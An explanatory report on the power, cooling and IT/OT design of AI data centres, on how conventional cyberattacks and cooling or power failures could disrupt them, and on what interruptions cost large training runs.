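# Cyberattacks on AI data centres: how denial-of-service, ransomware and software exploits disrupt computing, power and cooling

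## What is an AI data centre, and what are the three kinds of attack?

An AI data centre is a facility built mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of accelerators, which are chips specialised for machine-learning calculations. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves. Training means building a model from data, and a single run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and house hardware specialised for AI.

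AI data centres depend on networks and software, as hospitals and banks do, and the same cyberattacks can disrupt them. The most familiar are distributed denial of service (DDoS), ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws. An AI data centre feeds more electricity into each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, than an ordinary data centre does, and it must remove more heat. Because software runs the power and cooling equipment, an attack might do more harm at an AI data centre than at an ordinary one. This extra harm is called the amplified effect, and whether it exists depends on how the facility's parts are connected.

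### From the grid to the chip

Large sites can take their electricity straight from high-voltage transmission lines. NVIDIA, the market leader in AI chips, describes such a campus in its *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, published for firms that build with its chips. The lines carry more than 100 kilovolts (kV), which transformers lower to 34.5 kV. Protective relays measure the current and open the circuit breakers when they detect a fault. From the switchgear, one set of conductors feeds the GPUs and another feeds the "Core", meaning the network, storage and control computers that the whole site shares.

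Batteries connect to the same switchgear. Their controller sets when they charge and discharge, which smooths sudden changes in demand and covers short interruptions. In a longer outage, standby generators start and transfer switches move the load onto them. NVIDIA specifies two more generators than the load requires, aiming for 99.999% reliability for the Core's critical network and cooling equipment. The GPUs have a separate supply because they have a different availability target.

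*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda et al., 2026) describes the conventional route from there to the chip. A transformer lowers the supply to 480 volts in the United States, or 400 volts in Europe and Asia. The electricity then goes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load for seconds or minutes when the mains fails. The UPS controller monitors the incoming voltage and draws on the batteries when it drops out of range. A power distribution unit (PDU) sends the electricity along the hall, and a smaller PDU in each rack divides it among the power supplies. Rack PDUs contain fuses and breakers, and operators can switch many models on and off over a network. Some designers replace the central UPS with battery units inside the racks. Lee and colleagues note that this could save about 10% of the energy that power delivery consumes.

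Inside the rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current at 48 volts. Converters on each server tray lower the voltage again, and regulators beside the accelerator deliver less than one volt at hundreds or thousands of amperes. According to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), these regulators must respond in less than a microsecond to hold the chip's voltage steady.

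The 48-volt stage is reaching its limit. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack would need more than 20,000 amperes at 48 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts. Builders are therefore moving towards 800-volt direct current. Lee and colleagues also expect solid-state transformers, which use power electronics, to replace conventional ones once they become more reliable. More of the power supply would then depend on software, because a solid-state transformer needs a working controller, whereas a conventional transformer is passive.

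The computing side, rather than this equipment, determines how much power the chips draw. A job scheduler assigns work to accelerators, and power-management software caps their consumption. NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software, for example, measures consumption and moves unused allowance from one group of racks to another within the site's total.

### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, the heat passes first into a cold plate, a metal block with coolant flowing through channels inside it. NVIDIA's design supplies coolant to the rack at 45 °C, at a rate of at least 1.5 litres a minute for every kilowatt. At that rate, a coolant that holds heat about as well as water warms by roughly 10 °C as it passes through the rack. If the flow halves while the chips produce the same amount of heat, the coolant warms by twice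 as much.

The warmed coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, a heat exchanger and controls. The CDU passes the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. Digitalisation World's *CDUs* explains that the controller varies the pump speed to keep flow, pressure and temperature steady as the computing load changes. Engineers check these functions when they commission the equipment. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers describes trials that tested whether a CDU could hold a given flow and temperature, and how the remaining pump responded when one failed.

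The building's water carries the heat from the CDU to a central plant with chillers and more pumps. Each chiller's controller regulates the temperature of the water the chiller returns. At some sites, outdoor units called dry coolers then release the heat by using fans to draw air across finned tubes; other sites evaporate water in cooling towers. A separate, cooler water loop serves air handlers, which remove heat from equipment that has no cold plates. The building management system (BMS) is the software and controllers that supervise cooling, power and safety equipment. It determines which cooling machines run and sets their target temperatures.

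This pattern varies between sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW). The owner later added batteries, gas turbines and large arrays of dry coolers.

In NVIDIA's design, the cooling plant for the GPUs has no UPS. If the grid supply fails, the chilled water already in the loop absorbs heat until the generators come online and the plant restarts automatically. How long the water can do this depends on its volume and how much heat the chips produce, and the plant must restart within that time.

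### Information technology and operational technology

The building has two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) processes and stores data, and includes servers, storage and the networks between them. Operational technology (OT), which includes the BMS, runs physical equipment such as pumps, chillers and switchgear. A mistake in IT corrupts or delays a computation, whereas one in OT can stop a pump.

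Administrators run the IT systems through a layer called the management plane, which schedules jobs, configures servers and controls hardware remotely. It includes the cluster manager, a program that oversees all the servers, and a small management controller inside each server, which can cut that server's power even when the main processor has stopped responding. An intruder in the management plane can therefore do more than one who controls a single job.

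In an ordinary data centre, IT and OT can run with little contact because the building only has to supply steady power and cool air. Liquid-cooled AI racks need closer coordination, as NVIDIA's procedure for coolant leaks in its GB200 and GB300 racks shows. When a sensor in a compute tray detects liquid, the tray's management controller starts a shutdown timer and alerts the cluster manager. If the leak affects the whole rack, the cluster manager cuts the output of the rack's power supplies, while the BMS opens the circuit breakers and closes the coolant valves. For a row-level leak, the BMS cuts power to every rack in the row and stops the row's CDU. This response is sensible because liquid near live conductors is dangerous, but it depends on messages between IT and OT that can stop a large block of machines.

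NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* describes the newer and broader version of this link. The BMS publishes readings from racks, CDUs, chillers, breakers, batteries and generators to a shared message server, and IT programs subscribe to them. A few can also send requests back. For example, an AI agent may compute a better coolant temperature and request it, but the BMS determines whether to apply the change. NVIDIA strongly recommends that the BMS check each request against fixed limits on its size and rate of change, and return to a safe default if the values go out of range or stop arriving. Because these checks are only recommended, their strength will differ from site to site.

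Two kinds of protection limit what a fault or an intruder on one side can do to the other. Segmentation divides a network so that someone in one part cannot reach the rest. For this reason, NVIDIA advises operators to put the message server behind a firewall and encrypt its traffic. An interlock is a mechanism that forces equipment into a safe state whatever the control software commands, such as a cut-out that switches off an overheating device. An intruder who takes over the BMS may be able to change the BMS's own checks, but a well-designed interlock does not depend on the BMS.

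### Racks and sites in figures

The best current figures for ordinary racks come from *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which covered more than 800 data-centre owners and operators in April and May. Each respondent gave the most common rack density at their site. The average was just over 11 kilowatts (kW), or 7.8 kW without a small number of very dense facilities. At 76% of sites, no rack reached 30 kW.

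The current AI rack is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and is now entering full production. NVIDIA's documents give different power figures for it: the power-management guide uses 227 kW at the highest GPU setting, while the facilities design gives 330 kW for the cabinet. A different configuration in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* comes to about 225 kW, so the lower figure is not unique to one product. For the previous generation, the GB300 NVL72, Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled and 18 kW of air-cooled power. Vera Rubin is the first NVIDIA system to use liquid cooling throughout, according to remarks by the company's head of AI infrastructure in TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

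| | Ordinary rack | Current AI rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 7.8 kW typical, or 11 kW with the densest sites (Donnellan and colleagues) | 227 to 330 kW design maximum (NVIDIA) |
| Cooling | Mainly air | Liquid throughout (TechRepublic) |
| Utilisation | Many unrelated tasks, with a fairly steady total (Song and colleagues) | Site average of 60–80% of capacity (Epoch AI), with synchronised swings during training |

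On these figures, an AI rack needs at least 20 times as much power as an ordinary one. The comparison is slightly unfair because NVIDIA's figures are design limits, while the survey's are densities that operators report. But a Vera Rubin rack running at 60% of the lower limit would still draw about 136 kW, or 17 times the 7.8 kW figure.

Whole sites differ as sharply in power capacity. Uptime Institute (2026) found that 24% of the facilities in its survey had 30 MW or more of IT capacity, up from 12% in 2023. NVIDIA's example campus has 1,536 GPU racks with 110,592 GPUs, and allots 240 MW to computing and its cooling. The largest operating sites are several times bigger. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, updated on 23 November 2026, Colossus 2 ranks first with an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power, the capacity for computing hardware alone. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic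 uses, follows with 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third with 824 MW.

These rankings go out of date quickly. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an Epoch AI chart dated 6 November, put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the same estimate as in August. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's power estimates are also rough. About 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between 890 and 1,740 MW. Even the low end exceeds the city of San Diego's average demand of about 800 MW.

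### Three conventional attacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack exhausts a service's capacity with traffic or requests from many machines at once. The attacker may fill the network connection with junk data, or send requests that look legitimate and take a lot of computing to answer. The attacker does not need to break into anything, and the service can usually recover once the traffic stops or a filter removes it. Some attackers multiply their traffic by bouncing it off badly configured servers. This is called traffic amplification and is unrelated to the amplified effect.

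Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's systems so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The attacker must first break in, often through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. Many groups copy confidential data before they encrypt anything and threaten to publish it. The disruption outlasts the attack because the victim has to remove the intruder and rebuild systems from backups.

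Software exploitation means using a flaw in software or firmware, called a vulnerability, to make a system do something its owner did not permit. A working method of doing this is called an exploit. The result can be a crash, data theft or full control of a machine. Vendors publish thousands of vulnerabilities every year, but attackers use only a fraction of them, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Exploitation overlaps with ransomware because ransomware groups often use an exploit to get in.

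Security specialists call these attacks conventional because they work against any networked system. An attacker can use them on an AI data centre without knowing anything about machine learning. Attacks on the model might corrupt its training data or use carefully worded prompts to get round its safety rules. Physical attacks, such as cutting a cable or damaging a substation, need someone or something at the site. Because the conventional methods are the same everywhere, any amplified effect must come from the facility itself. Three couplings between the facility's parts could amplify an attack's effect.

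### Three couplings that could amplify an attack

**In every data centre, computing load drives power use and heat.** At an ordinary site, the load is the sum of many unrelated tasks, whose ups and downs largely cancel out. During AI training, however, thousands of GPUs perform the same computation in lockstep on different data, and Song and colleagues describe how their power demand rises and falls together. The cooling loops react much more slowly than the chips do. An attacker who can start, stop or alter large jobs may therefore gain some influence over the electrical and thermal load without touching a pump or breaker. How much influence is uncertain, because batteries and power-smoothing equipment are designed to absorb such swings. Computing also depends on power and cooling, and has to stop when either fails.

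**Software controls power and cooling.** Ordinary data centres also have a BMS, but AI sites may be more fragile because their design relies more on control software. NVIDIA's example campus allots 240 MW to computing and its cooling, although its racks would need 304 MW if each drew 198 kW, the lowest cabinet rating in the same document. This makes sense because few racks need their maximum at the same moment, and software can keep the total within the budget. NVIDIA therefore advises builders to size each rack's electrical supply and local cooling for the highest GPU setting, but the shared water loop for a lower one. Electrical protections and facility controls remain in place as a backup to the software.

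Warnings about this coupling often go beyond the evidence. *Why data centers are high-value targets for cyber attacks*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that tampering with cooling controls could disable chillers and cause GPU clusters to overheat, but cites no incident or experiment. The claim is plausible, but sites may differ in whether an intruder could reach those controls and whether interlocks would shut the equipment down before it was damaged.

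**Thousands of accelerators can work on one job.** If a web server fails at an ordinary data centre, others take over its visitors. In the usual form of AI training, however, the accelerators exchange results at every step, so one that stops can hold up all the rest. The job then restarts from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and repeats any work done since. In NVIDIA's campus design, a central network joins all the computing halls into one cluster, which extends this dependence beyond a single hall. A small fault in the wrong place could idle a very large amount of hardware. Inference is much less tightly coupled, because separate copies of a model can answer requests independently. Not every large site runs one enormous job, either. As Epoch AI points out, operators can divide a data centre among many workloads and users, and an interruption to one need not stop the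 others.

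## How quickly does an AI cluster stop when cooling or power fails?

If coolant stops flowing through a fully loaded AI rack, the chips can overheat within seconds. If the coolant keeps flowing but the building can no longer cool it, the chips may take one minute or several to overheat, depending on how much water the loop holds. Air-cooled servers usually take several minutes. Engineers call this interval the ride-through time. Backup equipment and staff have to act within it, whether a cyberattack or another fault stopped the cooling.

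### The heat balance

When nothing carries a rack's heat out of the building, the heat warms the coolant instead. Warming a mass m by a temperature difference ΔT takes an energy of mcΔT, where c is the specific heat capacity, the energy that one kilogram needs to warm by one degree. A rack with power P produces that much heat in a time

t = mcΔT / P

For water, c is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. Suppose a rack has its own 100 litres (100 kg) of water, which can warm by 20 °C before the chips become too hot. The water can absorb about 8.4 million joules. A rack drawing 130 kW produces this much heat in about 64 seconds, and a 10 kW rack in about 14 minutes. NVIDIA's current rack would take 37 seconds at 227 kW, the lower of the company's design figures.

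Only the power differs between these cases, so a designer could cancel the difference by adding water in proportion to the power. Each litre of water per kilowatt provides 4.2 seconds for every degree of warming. To cover a one-minute interruption while warming by no more than 10 °C, a loop would need 1.4 litres per kilowatt, or about 143 cubic metres for 100 megawatts of heat. Tanks of that size are practical but cost money and take up space. A short ride-through time is therefore partly a design choice, and it may differ widely between two AI data centres with identical racks.

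The calculation assumes that the rack's power is constant, the water is evenly mixed, and no heat escapes by another route. Above all, it assumes that coolant is still flowing past the chips.

### Warm coolant and stopped coolant

If the chillers, cooling towers or building water pumps fail, the CDUs may keep circulating liquid through the racks, but the liquid warms and the chips warm with it. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), which adds liquid-cooled racks to a building-simulation program, estimates a chip's peak temperature as the temperature of the coolant entering the rack plus the heat multiplied by a thermal resistance. The thermal resistance is the number of degrees by which the chip must exceed the coolant to shed each watt. At constant power and flow, the product of heat and resistance does not change, so the chip warms by one degree for each degree the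 incoming coolant warms. The time available can then be calculated from the heat balance.

If the CDU's own pumps stop, the water in the rest of the loop can no longer absorb the chip's heat. The heat builds up in the chip, the cold plate and the small amount of liquid trapped inside the plate. The thermal resistance also rises as the flow falls.

The most detailed public measurements of this failure are old. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, a 2017 conference paper, switched off both circulation pumps in a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers at Binghamton University. They timed how long the processors ran before throttling, which means cutting their own clock speed to produce less heat. The most powerful servers, with processors rated at 160 watts, gave these times:

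| Processor load | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

The load mattered much more than the coolant temperature. Making the coolant 25 °C colder gained only 11 seconds at full load. AI training keeps its processors busy, so colder coolant gives it little extra time.

No comparable measurements for current AI chips seem to be public. In *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, the engineering society ASHRAE, which writes widely used guidelines for data-centre cooling, invited bids by December 2025 for the missing research. It noted that nobody had published acceptable rates of temperature rise for liquid-cooled, high-density processors, and asked for tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts. It put the thermal time constant of air-cooled servers at 5 to 10 minutes,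 but this describes how fast a server warms rather than when it throttles, so it is not directly comparable with the Binghamton results. ASHRAE also wrote that air-cooled halls could typically lose cooling for at least one minute, and often several, before servers had to slow down.

The Binghamton results allow a rough estimate for a 1,000-watt chip. When the pumps stopped, the processor was drawing about 140 watts and was 26 °C below its throttling point. A 1,000-watt chip with the same margin and heat capacity would throttle in about three seconds. That is probably too short, because a bigger chip has a bigger cold plate. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), a simulation study, uses a combined heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree for eight GPUs, including all their metal and water. At 1,000 watts each and with the same 26 °C margin,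 they would throttle after 39 seconds. That is probably too long, because heat cannot spread evenly through all that material once the flow stops. The true time for many current GPUs should lie between the two estimates.

Industry estimates are mostly consistent with this range. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a report from the Uptime Institute's research arm, estimates that cold plates with ordinary liquid coolant have "seconds" after a pump failure. Cold plates in which the coolant boils have 30 to 60 seconds, and servers submerged in a tank of coolant have minutes. Vertiv, which sells cooling and backup-power equipment, warns in *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. That is shorter than even the pessimistic estimate above, and Vertiv cites no test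 for it.

A partial loss of flow is much less serious. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off one of the two pumps, the flow fell by 32%, but a processor tested at that lower flow warmed by less than 1 °C. Their rack was only about a third full, so each server had coolant to spare, but they calculated that a full rack would not have throttled either. The server maker Supermicro (2026) nevertheless writes that even "a minor flow disruption" can cause throttling or hardware failure in seconds. At NVIDIA's recommended flow, coolant warms by about 10 °C in the rack, and a 32% reduction would raise this to about 15 °C. The extra 5 °C could make a chip throttle if it was already near its limit, but it is far from enough to destroy one.

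### From throttling to shutdown

An overheating chip throttles, or slows itself down, before it fails. NVIDIA's *Runbook* for monitoring GPUs describes the temperature threshold at which this happens. Throttling immediately reduces the heat a chip produces because the chip uses less electricity. In the Binghamton tests, throttling was enough to stabilise the processors' temperature with no coolant flowing, although they could do little useful work in that state. Those servers also had fans, which normally removed about a quarter of the processors' heat, so throttling is less likely to be enough in a rack cooled entirely by liquid.

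If the temperature keeps rising, the chip switches itself off. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature* gives the example of a fan-cooled GPU that slows at 92 °C and shuts down at 95 °C. The limits vary by model, but a gap of three degrees leaves little time between the two stages. Network equipment has similar protection. NVIDIA's manual for its Spectrum-6 switches lists a warning at 100 °C, a firmware shutdown at 110 °C and a hardware shutdown at 120 °C. The hardware shutdown should still work if a fault or an intruder stops the firmware from working.

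Equipment outside the chip can act sooner. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* describes fast protection logic that responds to a loss of flow as well as to a hot component. A flow sensor can detect a stopped pump before the chips have warmed much, giving the controller a few extra seconds to cut the power. The building's protections are slower. In *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021), the monitoring system turns off servers or whole racks when the air entering them exceeds a set temperature. Staff can also shut machines down by hand.

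Moving jobs to other servers is a gentler option if there is time. Alkharabsheh and colleagues showed that a processor without coolant flow stayed within safe limits once they removed its load, and they suggested transferring jobs to servers that still had cooling. But this may be too slow for dense equipment. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a 25-kilogram computing module that produces 5 kW of heat and suddenly loses its cooling. The module warms by 0.4 °C a second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, and that moving jobs can preserve the service but cannot be the main protection for the chip. The module is meant for space, but the same calculation applies on the ground.

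A cooling failure usually stops a cluster rather than destroying it, because cutting the power removes the source of the heat, and the heat already stored in the metal and coolant dissipates. Saridou and colleagues write that attacks on cooling "can cause a complete meltdown", but the automatic shutdowns they describe exist to prevent permanent damage. An attacker who wanted to destroy chips by overheating them would have to defeat several layers of protection, some of them inside the chips.

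Cooling failures can still damage hardware. Vertiv warns that memory, voltage regulators and storage may have weaker thermal protection than the processor and may be damaged as heat builds up around them. Vertiv is a vendor, but its warning is plausible because a chip's temperature sensor does not measure every component on the board. Alkharabsheh and colleagues add that long periods at high temperature make a chip less reliable even if it survives. Leaks are a more direct danger. According to Davis and Bizo, a water leak inside a server affects the electronics in "effectively zero" time. The short circuit typically means replacing the hardware, water may spill onto other machines in the rack, and the repair is likely to require shutting down everything on the same coolant loop.

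### Power failures and the pumps

Without batteries, a power cut stops servers almost at once, because their power supplies store enough energy for only a few hundredths of a second. Batteries in the UPS can keep them running for a time t = E / P, where E is the batteries' usable energy and P is the power drawn. Ten kilowatt-hours would run a 130 kW rack for under five minutes and a 10 kW rack for an hour. But designers size batteries for the load they expect, so an AI data centre does not necessarily have less battery time than an ordinary one.

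The pumps are often the weaker point. If a UPS feeds only the computers, the chips keep running and producing heat after the pumps stop. If the chips lost power too, they would stop producing heat. Davis and Bizo write that most data centres leave cooling off the UPS to save money, and that cooling restarts only once the generators are running, which can take up to a minute. An air-cooled hall warms during that minute, but usually not enough to affect the servers. A cold-plate system near its cooling capacity may last only a few seconds.

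Alkharabsheh and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their measurements and recommended putting the circulation pumps on a UPS. This costs far less than backing up the whole cooling plant, because the pumps use much less electricity than the chillers. As long as the pumps keep water moving past the chips, the water in the loop can absorb heat until the chillers restart. NVIDIA's campus design relies on this stored water because its GPU cooling plant has no UPS.

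NVIDIA says that buildings for its GB200 clusters should generally meet the Uptime Institute's Tier 3 standard or an equivalent, under which staff can maintain any part without interrupting service. According to Davis and Bizo, only fault-tolerant standards, the next level up, require continuous cooling. The cooling pumps in a Tier 3 building may therefore stop during a power failure until the generators start.

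Some designs for AI racks provide continuous cooling. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024), a reference design with 48 racks of 130 kW each, has a separate, duplicated UPS for the cooling system. Slides from Datacenter Forum describe a 4-megawatt design with continuous cooling, 130 kW racks and eight coolant distribution units, two more than it needs.

It is unclear how many operators build this way. Vertiv, which sells backup power equipment, says that most liquid-cooling installations have no dedicated backup power. ASHRAE, which has less commercial interest in the answer, also wrote that operators typically do not connect chillers and pumps to a UPS. Practice may be changing quickly. Davis (2026), in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance*, found that liquid cooling for AI had spread faster than the standards for running it, so approaches to resilience vary across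 the industry.

Cooling can fail even without a complete blackout. Modern pumps use variable-speed drives, which adjust the motor to the cooling demand, and Vertiv says a voltage dip of 10 to 15% can trip a drive and stop the flow. The computers may keep running on their UPS while this happens. A UPS designed for computers may not tolerate the surge of current that a pump motor draws when it starts, so Vertiv recommends a separate UPS for the pumps.

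### What accidental failures have done

The following cooling failures at working sites were accidents, not attacks, and none took place at a large AI data centre. They are evidence about what causes such failures and how sites recover, but not about how fast an AI rack overheats.

The best-documented case is a cooling failure that stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, in November 2025. CME rents space in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, from the operator CyrusOne. CyrusOne later acknowledged that on 26 November, staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers when preparing them for freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The mistake overloaded the cooling system, although the building never lost power.

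The failure developed slowly. CyrusOne first told customers about a problem at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). At 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later, CME announced that it had halted its markets. By then the temperature inside had passed 38 °C, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

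Despite this much warning, trading stopped for more than 10 hours. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. The exchange had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because the information it had suggested a short interruption. To recover, CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. CME had restored all its trading operations by the end of Friday 28 November, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that futures opened normally on Sunday evening.

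The building's age contributed to the outage. According to Carrier Management (2025), the roughly 20-year-old site had an outdated design and did not automate critical functions. A new AI data centre should respond faster, but its greater automation also makes it more dependent on control software. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* uses the CME outage to argue that spare chillers offer little protection when the fault lies in something they share, such as controls, pipes, power feeds or operating procedures.

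On 30 August 2023, a momentary dip in the utility's voltage tripped cooling units at one of Microsoft's Azure data centres in the Sydney area. Staff could not restart enough chillers in time, and as temperatures rose, Microsoft shut down some servers to protect the hardware. Some services took more than a day to recover.

Backup equipment caused an outage at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, on 29 August 2025. The laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025), a set of slides from four days later, traces the failure to a blown inverter, the part of a UPS that turns battery power into alternating current. The fault took 1.2 megawatts offline, including up to 40 racks of computing equipment and up to 40 more of storage and infrastructure. It also caused every chiller and water pump to shut down. The room overheated, so staff began switching off computers that still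 had power.

Engineers restored the supply by bypassing the failed UPS, then restarted the chillers and pumps, and finally the computers. The bypass connected the equipment directly to the grid, so any significant grid disturbance could have stopped it again until the repair was complete. Brookhaven had three sets of chillers and pumps, each on a different UPS, so the loss of one UPS should have left two sets running. Four days later, staff still did not know why all three had stopped.

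## What does an interruption cost a training run or an AI service?

When one server fails, a large training run typically stops for about ten minutes, repeats some work and then takes a while to regain full speed. On 10,000 GPUs, this wastes tens of thousands of dollars of computing time. If the whole cluster stops for several hours, the loss is several hundred thousand dollars. An AI service that answers requests loses very little work when it stops, but its users notice immediately.

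### Why one server can stop thousands

At every training step, accelerators exchange proposed changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that define it. The accelerators add these changes together, apply the total and start the next step with identical copies of the model. If one accelerator does not deliver its changes, the others cannot compute the total, so they wait.

A training run cannot easily continue without a failed machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual communication software needs a complete list of participants when it starts and cannot change it later. Every GPU therefore has to restart, even if only one has failed.

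Sometimes the job hangs instead of crashing. When the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs, failed network cards stalled the run without producing an error, until a watchdog timer stopped it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Such a timeout can take 30 or 60 minutes, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), so ByteDance checks its network equipment every 30 seconds.

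### How a restart works

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the state of the optimiser that updates them, and the run's position in the training data. Reflection's full checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each. After a failure, the operator's software stops the job, replaces the faulty machine, reconnects all the GPUs and loads the latest checkpoint.

These stages mostly have to happen in order, so their delays add up. *FFTrainer* (2025) points out that machines usually load their part of the checkpoint only after the network connections are back. Some delays also grow with the size of the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

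Restart time also depends on factors other than cluster size. Reflection's median restart took 9.7 minutes: 5.5 to detect the failure, stop the job and find machines, and 4.2 to start the training program. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management company Lablup, covers a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, where loading the checkpoint and training data alone took 33 minutes on average. The storage system delivered only about a fifth of its maximum speed.

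The job is still slow when it resumes. Reflection's run typically needed 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. It used 21% of the GPUs' theoretical computing power at full speed, but averaged 18% when these slow periods were included. Across 103 restarts, that difference equals about half an hour of lost full-speed training per restart, which is longer than the restart itself took.

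### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, while infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. Suppose that each save pauses training for a time δ, the job saves once every T, and failures occur a time M apart on average. Saving consumes a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure can come at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys T/2 of work, and repeating this work consumes a fraction T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives

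T = √(2δM)

Young published this formula in 1974, and Daly later refined it to account for recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013). If saving takes one minute and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes about 5.3% of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 5.3%. A ten-minute restart after each failure adds 5.6%, however often the job saves, so the job makes progress about 84% of the time.

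A moderate error in the interval between saves wastes little time. On Lablup's cluster, saving took about 18 seconds and failures came 56 hours apart, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The interval was 134 minutes for most of the run, but this raised the share of time spent saving and repeating work only from 1.3% to 2.2%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, derived the same formula and saved every 48 minutes.

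Faster saving helps more. ByteDance and Reflection both copy the job's state into ordinary memory and write it to storage while training continues, so δ is only the short pause that remains. If that pause were one second in the three-hour example, the best interval between saves would be about two and a half minutes, and the combined loss of time would fall from 10.5% to 1.4%. Wan and colleagues saved after every step while slowing training by less than 1%.

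### The cost of one outage

Rental prices give a rough value for lost GPU time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300, the GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for November, but this covers a group of recent GPUs that includes a cheaper consumer card. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October. Large customers may pay less than advertised prices.

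The table applies both B300-era prices to a 10,000-GPU job that saves its progress every 19 minutes. It rounds Reflection's figures to 10 minutes for the restart and 30 minutes for the slow period afterwards.

| | One server fails and a spare replaces it | The whole cluster stops for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Outage and restart | 10 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes |
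| Slow running afterwards | Equivalent to 30 minutes | Equivalent to 30 minutes |
| Accelerator-hours lost | 8,250 | 68,250 |
| Value at $5.45 an hour | $45,000 | $372,000 |
| Value at $10.85 an hour | $90,000 | $741,000 |

Idle time accounts for 90% of the loss in the six-hour outage, so faster repairs would reduce the loss, but more frequent checkpoints would barely help. If all 110,592 GPUs in NVIDIA's example campus were working on one job, the same outage would cost between $4.1 million and $8.2 million. These sums exclude damaged equipment and the commercial cost of finishing a model late.

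### Failures in recent runs

The three-hour example is close to what Meta experienced when it trained Llama 3, a model it released in 2024. That run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. More recent reports show a wide range:

| Operator | GPUs in the job | Average time between interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
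| ByteDance (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | Not given | Up to 97% |
| Reflection | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77% overall, 92% after fixes |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 hours | Not given |

Meta's figure of 2.6 hours is calculated from its rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, assuming eight GPUs per server. Reflection's 77% is lower partly because the company used the cluster for other work during 1.7 of the 21.9 days. Excluding that time, the figure would be about 83%.

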